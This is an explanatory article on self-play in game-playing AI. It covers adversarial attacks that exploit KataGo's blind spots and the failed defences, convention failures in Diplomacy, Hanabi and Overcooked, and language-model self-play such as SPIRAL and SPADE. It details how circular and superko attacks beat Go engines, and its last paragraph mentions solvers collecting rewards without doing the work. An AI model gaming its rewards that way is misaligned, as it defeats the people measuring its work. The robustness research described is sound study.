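The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This is a problem for the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Go may come close to fitting that picture among players who are trying to play well, but a weak player that specialises in one flaw can beat a program near the top.

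Other programs share KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the team. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations per move.

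### Trying to repair it

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had it begin 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a circular attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 simulations per move. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

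Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. One was nine rounds of an arms race, in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and an adversary against the latest KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

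| Defended program | Adversary | Compute, as a share of the program's | Wins at 512 simulations | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | The last round's adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | A newly trained adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
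| Vision transformer | Circular | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The compute figures include the training of the older adversary from which each new one started. This explains the last row, since the transformer had a short training run of 563 GPU-days and adapting the existing adversary to it took only about 410 GPU-days.

All three defences made attacks harder, and the two that trained on attacks largely withstood the ones they had seen, but newly trained adversaries still beat all three. The nine-round program was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended network it started from. Most of the new attacks were variations on the circle, with a different size of ring or different stones inside it. An amateur can defend against most of them by capturing the inner group. Against the new adversary that beat the nine-round program, a player only has to avoid filling the last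 empty point beside their own stones.

The gift attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture and the adversary's dead group comes back to life. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer wrote that the rule almost never changes which move is best. The same shape is harmless in many ordinary games, so the network seems to have learned to ignore the rule when the shape appears. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and extra search fixes it far more easily than it fixes the circle attack.

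The transformer's failure suggests that the network type isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way gives a program little reason to explore. They didn't test this by training a Go program with a league or another more varied method. The developer's explanation fits theirs. Circular groups are rare in self-play, and they vary in size, in the stones inside them and in how many empty points each group has left. The network doesn't carry over enough of what it has learned from ordinary fights.

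A better network design may still reduce the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of network layer. On 24 of the original adversary's games, this cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they trained these networks on human games, and KataGo's own repairs had passed the same kind of test, against a fixed set of old attacks.

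By 2026, KataGo had improved, but its weakness was not completely fixed. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that the network now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations to cover with examples. According to KataGo's website, the current public run included 93.4 million training games in the spring of 2026, and its ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. That summer KataGo adopted a transformer design, which the analysis service AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here* credits with fewer errors in complicated fights. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how easily a new adversary would beat the 2026 networks.

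### Do the attacks need strange play or special access?

One objection is that these results have little bearing on real games, because nobody trying to play good Go builds the adversary's positions. Professionals and amateurs used KataGo for about three years before the team found the flaw, apparently without anyone exploiting it. Unlike any human opponent, the adversary could also run KataGo's network on any position and practise against a copy that never changed.

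This argument supports KataGo's average strength and its usefulness for analysing ordinary games well, but it is a poor defence of the claim that nobody can beat it. The adversary's moves are legal, and an equilibrium strategy has to hold up against any legal moves, including strange ones. A program should also expect strange play once its opponents care more about winning than about playing well.

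Finding the weakness took access to the program, but using it mostly doesn't. Pelrine worked from game records and beat a bot whose network he couldn't query. Other people have used circular attacks against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code isn't public. Repairs have made the attack harder to use. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network when it played without search, but according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack requires more precision as the program searches more and is difficult for people to learn.

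The million games used to train an adversary also matter when judging other programs, because their opponents had far fewer games to find a weakness. Pim Niemeijer had 20 against Ataraxos's fixed strategy, and the Generals.io agent's main opponent had 256.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He played with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the handicap was worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during Shin's turns.

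Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he started the third 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and won by 11.5 points. Such estimates come from programs and don't measure a human's chances against KataGo, as Shin's loss in the first game showed.

Even in the games he won, Shin lost part of his head start, roughly 13 points in one and 7 in the other. Some of this was deliberate, since he avoided fights and gave up points for safety. The match measures how large a head start the best human needs against KataGo at this speed. Two stones seem to be about enough, but three games are too few to be sure. A player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would still win a three-game match about a quarter of the time.

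The result was a surprise because KataGo had previously won overwhelmingly against professionals at two stones. Accounts of the games describe careful, territorial Go with no circular groups, so the result isn't evidence of a new blind spot. The win also came with a handicap. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had no handicap against AlphaGo, and won one game out of eight between them.

Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The writer also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already done so. Shin was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, and 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that he did it with a two-stone handicap.

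### Nim

In some games, self-play fails even when no one is looking for a weakness. *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) tests an AlphaZero-style program on the children's game Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The program learned to play well with few heaps, but its progress slowed dramatically as the game grew. Changing the training settings made little difference.

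Nim has a perfect strategy that a child can learn. The player writes each heap as a sum of different powers of two, so 3 becomes 2 + 1, 5 becomes 4 + 1 and 6 becomes 4 + 2. If every power appears an even number of times, the player to move will lose against correct play. This happens with heaps of 3, 5 and 6, where 4, 2 and 1 each appear twice. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the 1 appears three times, and the player to move can win by taking one counter from any heap.

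The difficulty arises because Nim is impartial, meaning that both players have the same moves and neither owns any pieces. Half of a chessboard gives some information about who is winning, since an extra queen there probably means an advantage, but part of a Nim position gives almost none. Suppose there are three heaps of up to seven counters and one is covered. Whatever the other two contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the covered heap (counting zero) makes the position a loss for the player to move.

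Neural networks usually learn by finding partial clues and refining them. Nim has hardly any, because who is winning depends on whether certain counts are odd or even across the whole position. Networks find such odd-or-even rules, called parity functions, hard to learn even from correct examples, and self-play makes this harder because its early examples come from near-random games. Search doesn't solve the problem in a large game either, because it needs useful value estimates to improve on the network's moves until it is close enough to the end to reach final results.

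*Impartial Games* separates two levels of mastery. A champion wins from the normal starting position, while an expert finds the right move in every legal position. Ordinary matches test only for the champion level. The distinction also applies to KataGo, which plays very well in the positions its games usually reach but badly in some that an amateur could handle.

A few lines of code can play Nim perfectly. A developer could also give the network the odd-or-even counts as inputs, much as KataGo receives information about ladders. That would probably solve the problem, but only because a human had already worked out the strategy.

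## Does self-play work with more than two sides, with partners, or in language models?

Self-play works in games with more than two sides or with partners, as long as copies of the program fill the other seats. It often fails when the program plays with unfamiliar players, because these games have several good but incompatible ways to play, and each training run settles on one. In language models, self-play on small text games improves play and raises scores on reasoning tests, but reruns in 2026 found smaller gains than the first experiment.

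### Why two opposed sides are a special case

An equilibrium strategy's safety against any opponent depends on the game having two opposed sides. At equilibrium the opponent already plays a best response, so it can't raise its own payoff, or lower the player's, by switching strategies. Two programs that learned different equilibria can therefore play each other without either doing worse than at its own equilibrium. Each is guaranteed at least its side's value, and because the two values add up to zero, neither can get more.

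Games with a shared goal offer no such protection. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and both score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they crash:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two programs each score 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. If a program starts out keeping left 55% of the time and trains with a copy of itself, keeping left earns 0.55 on average and keeping right earns 0.45, so training pushes it towards always keeping left. Another run that starts at 45% ends up always keeping right. Both programs score 1 with their own copies and 0 with each other. Over many pairs of separately trained programs, the average score is 0.5, the same as if they chose sides at random.

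A third player causes the same trouble even when the game is zero-sum. Suppose three players each choose left or right, and the odd one out pays one chip to each of the others. Everyone choosing left is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching alone, and the same is true of everyone choosing right. A program that learned to choose left loses two chips every round when it plays with two programs that learned to choose right.

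Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the players end up in. A convention is a shared habit that settles this question. Low regret doesn't settle it, because outside two-player zero-sum games it guarantees only the weaker kind of equilibrium described earlier.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Every turn, they write secret orders for their units and reveal them together. One player's unit can support another player's move, but the support counts only if it names exactly the move the other player ordered. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. In a draw, each surviving player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. For example, players with 17, 10 and 7 centres get 66%, 23% and 11%.

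In 2021 Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, described DORA, the first agent to learn the version without negotiation entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so DORA can't compare them all. In each position it works in four steps:

1. A proposal network suggests a short list of order sets for every player.
2. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among the listed sets, using a value network to judge the position that each combination leads to.
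3. The program changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in the better candidates. If one of the new sets beats the current equilibrium by enough, it joins the list and the program repeats step 2.
4. DORA picks its orders from the equilibrium, or occasionally a random candidate. The proposal network learns the equilibrium's probabilities, and the value network learns its value.

The loop resembles AlphaZero's, with a search one turn deep. Step 3 matters because good orders can be extremely rare. In one position the researchers describe, only two of Austria's possible order sets break an otherwise strong French position, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries.

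DORA was first tested on a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where the theory of zero-sum games applies. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, and scored 87% on average. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, the average was 78%. DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium. An adversary that started from DORA's networks and trained only to beat it won 90.5% of their games.

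In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, the strongest earlier agent they tested, combines search with networks trained on human games.

| One seat | Six seats | Score of the one seat |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
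| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Self-play from a human start | 0.5% |
| DORA | Self-play from a human start | 2.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA are the best evidence for incompatible conventions. A single copy from either run did badly against six copies from the other. If one run were simply weaker, the other should have scored above 14.3%, an even share among seven players, when it was the outsider. Six copies of one program can anticipate each other's orders in a way an outsider can't. But there were only two runs, and nobody measured how close either came to an equilibrium of the seven-player game.

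Pluribus didn't have this trouble at six-player poker, perhaps because poker players don't need each other's help to make progress. In Diplomacy they do.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

The agent with a human start in the table began from networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play. It did best when training stopped early and the proposal network stayed fixed throughout, so that every set of orders it considered was one a human might choose. This agent scored more than three times as much as DORA against six copies of SearchBot. It still did badly among copies of DORA, so the human data taught it human conventions but not how to adapt to any group of players.

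Later Diplomacy agents built the pull towards human play into the learning rule. They use the kind of penalty that magnetic mirror descent uses, but with a policy that imitates people in place of the random "magnet". A player who weighs an action's value u(a) against a penalty of strength α for straying from the human policy τ will choose

π(a), proportional to τ(a) · e^(u(a)/α).

The driving game shows why this helps. Suppose 90% of people keep right. With α = 1, self-play settles on keeping right about 96% of the time, even if the program starts by always keeping left. With α = 0.1, a program that starts by keeping left continues to do so, because the reward for matching its own copy outweighs the penalty. The penalty has to be strong enough to remove the wrong convention but weak enough to let the program improve on human play.

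Diplodocus, an agent from the same research group, trained this way. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of it had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. This is better evidence than the matches against SearchBot because the agent had to work with real people's habits.

### Hanabi

Conventions matter most when the players are partners. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. Giving a hint, such as pointing out all the blue cards in a partner's hand, uses a turn and one of a limited number of tokens. Since hints are scarce, good players infer more than their literal content, and self-play can settle on almost any convention for what a hint implies.

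Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compared training methods by pairing agents from separate runs. For each method they trained 12 agents, three runs for each of four network designs:

| Training method | Score with the partner it trained with | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
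| Self-play, also predicting its own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The two methods' agents score almost equally with familiar partners, so a developer who looked only at those scores couldn't tell which method's agents can also cooperate with strangers. In one failure, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

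Other-play changes the partner during training. The program still plays with a copy of itself, but the copy sees the game with its labels shuffled. In Hanabi the shuffled labels are the colours, since swapping blue and red everywhere changes nothing about the rules. The program then looks for the policy with the highest average score over all such shuffles φ:

π* = argmax E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the expected score and π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy. A code that depends on one particular colour stops working, because the two players no longer agree on which colour that is.

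Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who pick at random from the nine match one time in nine and average 0.11, while strangers who both pick the tenth get 0.9 every time. Self-play always settles on one of the nine, which scores 1 in training but usually fails with strangers. Other-play chooses the tenth, but it can't help in the driving game, where neither option stands out.

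Shuffling the colours also leaves some codes intact. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works under every shuffle but confuses a partner who doesn't know the code. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to a broader set of transformations that preserve the expected score of good play, which also improved cooperation between separately trained agents.

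Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85%. In 20 comparisons on identical decks, the other-play agent scored higher in 15, tied in 2 and scored lower in 3. The self-play agent had scored 23.99 with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, so even good results with such similar agents didn't predict how it would do with people.

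### Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with a program that imitated a human.

The shuffling trick needs a list of symmetries, which a cooking game may not have. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) instead trained an agent with a population of partners, a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents by ordinary self-play from different random starts, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent (untrained, at half its final score, and fully trained), which made 96 partners. A new agent then learned to cook with all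 of them. The partners never changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

| New partner | Soups delivered, trained with all 96 | Soups delivered, trained with the 32 finished agents |
|---|---|---|
| Program that imitates humans | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Varying the partners' skill mattered more than varying their network designs, which added nothing once the population included older versions of the agents. An agent that has trained only with experts seems to depend on its partner being in the right place at the right time.

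In a study with 114 people, Strouse and colleagues also found that fictitious co-play scored higher than self-play, a population whose members trained together, and an agent trained with an imitation of human players. The participants preferred it too. The comparison with the agent trained with the imitation is less conclusive because the imitation learned from only about a dozen recorded games.

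A varied population still covers only the behaviour that its own training rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient to make, so every partner in the population makes it. When a human wanted to make tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners spoiled the plan. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on deliberately different conventions, and one of them was the only agent to beat 3.25, the average score of people playing with an expert human partner. The evidence is weak, because the p-value of 0.045 barely passes the usual threshold and the study tested several agents.

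### SPIRAL: a language model playing itself

Language models first became known for strong Diplomacy play through Cicero (2022), which paired a negotiation model with a separate planner. Cicero was built to win at Diplomacy, while *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used games to test whether self-play would make a language model better at reasoning in general.

One study trained a language model through self-play on three two-player zero-sum games in text form: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade resources that each values differently. One model plays both seats. On each turn it reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. At the end, the game program gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or 0 each for a draw. A policy gradient update then makes the winner's text more likely.

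The two seats are rarely equal, which makes the raw result misleading. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games, draws 10% and loses 30%, an average of +0.3. Across both seats the average is always 0, so with a single average every move from the first seat would look 0.3 better than expected, good or bad. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average *b* for each game and seat, and learns from the difference:

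A = R − b, with b updated after each game to 0.95 · b + 0.05 · R.

In the example, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

Liu and colleagues matched Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the three training games and three new ones. Its average win rate rose from 18.7% before training to 59.5% after. Much of that gain may come from learning to take part at all, because before training the model did worse at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player that moves at random. A version of the same model trained in the usual way to follow instructions already won 57.6%.

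They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly mathematics with some science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model:

| Model | Untrained | Imitating the larger model | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
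| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains are large for base models, which have only learned to continue text, but at most 2 points for the two models that had further training beforehand. Some of the base models' improvement therefore probably comes from general practice in answering questions step by step, which other training also provides.

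Training against a fixed opponent worked less well than self-play. A model trained against a Gemini model went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off. Similarly, in *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games, while the self-play version could play them.

SPIRAL used few games by the standards of board-game programs. It trained for 400 steps of 128 samples, which is at most 51,200 games, and fewer if one game supplied several samples. TD-Gammon 2.1 played about 30 times that maximum. SPIRAL's model had already learned the language and many of the rules, but each game took a lot of computation because the model can write thousands of words per move. Training took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips, or at least 14 chip-seconds per game, compared with 0.06 for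 Ataraxos on the same type of chip.

### Reruns and larger runs

Later evidence supports a modest benefit. Yuan and colleagues tested SPIRAL alongside their own method, which adds a small version of Hanabi to the training games, on a Qwen3-4B model that already reasons well. The average over seven tests was 60.7% before training, 63.8% after SPIRAL and 62.8% after their method. When several copies of the model debated or worked together on a problem, their method raised the average by 3.0 to 3.5 points and SPIRAL raised it by about 1.

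Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The retrained model scored 45% on the AMC-23 mathematics contest, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas the original paper reports a rise from 42% to 62%. The contest set has only 40 questions, so the 5-point drop is two questions, but the 17-point gap between the rerun and the original result is harder to attribute to chance. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the rerun matched the original at about 42%. The rerun may have been smaller than the original, since Feng and colleagues' own training took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with 200 in the original.

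In October 2026 Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, tried to scale the idea up. A language model wrote 26 new games, which they expanded, together with the three from SPIRAL, into 336 variants. Each model first learned to imitate a larger model playing these games, and then trained by self-play. The scores are averages over 13 tests:

| Model | Untrained | SPIRAL's games: imitation | Then self-play | GameSmith's games: imitation | Then self-play |
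|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Self-play added 0.2 to 1.9 points on SPIRAL's games and 0.3 to 2.8 on the larger collection. Removing the larger model's written reasoning from the training games cut the Qwen3-4B-Base score from 45.5% to 28.8%. About 1,000 recorded games gave nearly all of the benefit of imitation, and adding more kinds of games helped more than adding more recordings.

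SPIRAL's separate averages also became unstable on hundreds of variants, because the model played each one too rarely for a reliable average. Scores peaked early and then fell below their starting point. GameSmith plays each sampled game five times. The baseline for each result blends the average of the other four with a prediction from similar games. If the other four average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3.

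Members of the SPIRAL team carried out the largest run, *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of up to 30 billion weights. They write that self-play at this scale is often unstable. One model plays two roles, but the roles aren't opponents in a game with a winner. As designer, the model writes a small program that sets a task, along with a hint. As solver, it attempts the task with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is the difference between the two results. Tasks that are impossible or already easy earn the designer nothing, because the hint makes no difference. The 30-billion-weight model scored an average of 5.3 points higher over eight tests than the best version trained on a fixed set of tasks.

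### What an exact result is worth

A game with fixed rules gives a training signal that most language tasks lack. A program can decide who won a game of tic-tac-toe by checking eight lines, which takes very little computation, and persuasive wording can't change the result. An essay or a piece of medical advice needs a person or another model to judge it, and that judgment is slower and sometimes wrong.

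Self-play fine-tuning is a different method with a similar name. The model learns to make its answers more like a set of reference answers than its earlier versions' answers were, and there is no winner. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that scores stopped improving after about three of six rounds. It explains the method as a form of imitation, so the reference answers limit how much the model can improve.

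A game's result is exact, but it shows only who won. In Kuhn poker, a model can fold correctly because "a bet usually means a strong card" or because it calculated the expected value of each choice, and it earns the same reward either way. Feng and colleagues argue that only the calculation is likely to help with mathematics, so they had GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of games and used those scores to adjust the rewards. Their model scored 60% on AMC-23, higher than both the untrained model and the SPIRAL rerun. However, this makes the reward depend on a model's judgement again, although two other models gave the reasoning broadly similar scores.

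When a language model writes the games, the results are only as reliable as the code. GameSmith does not let the model control the code that assigns rewards. It also has a second model program each new game from the same written rules, and it discards the game if the two versions ever produce different results. SPADE has less protection because the designer writes the reward code itself, so its developers had to add checks on each new task and safeguards against rewards that the solver could collect without doing the work.
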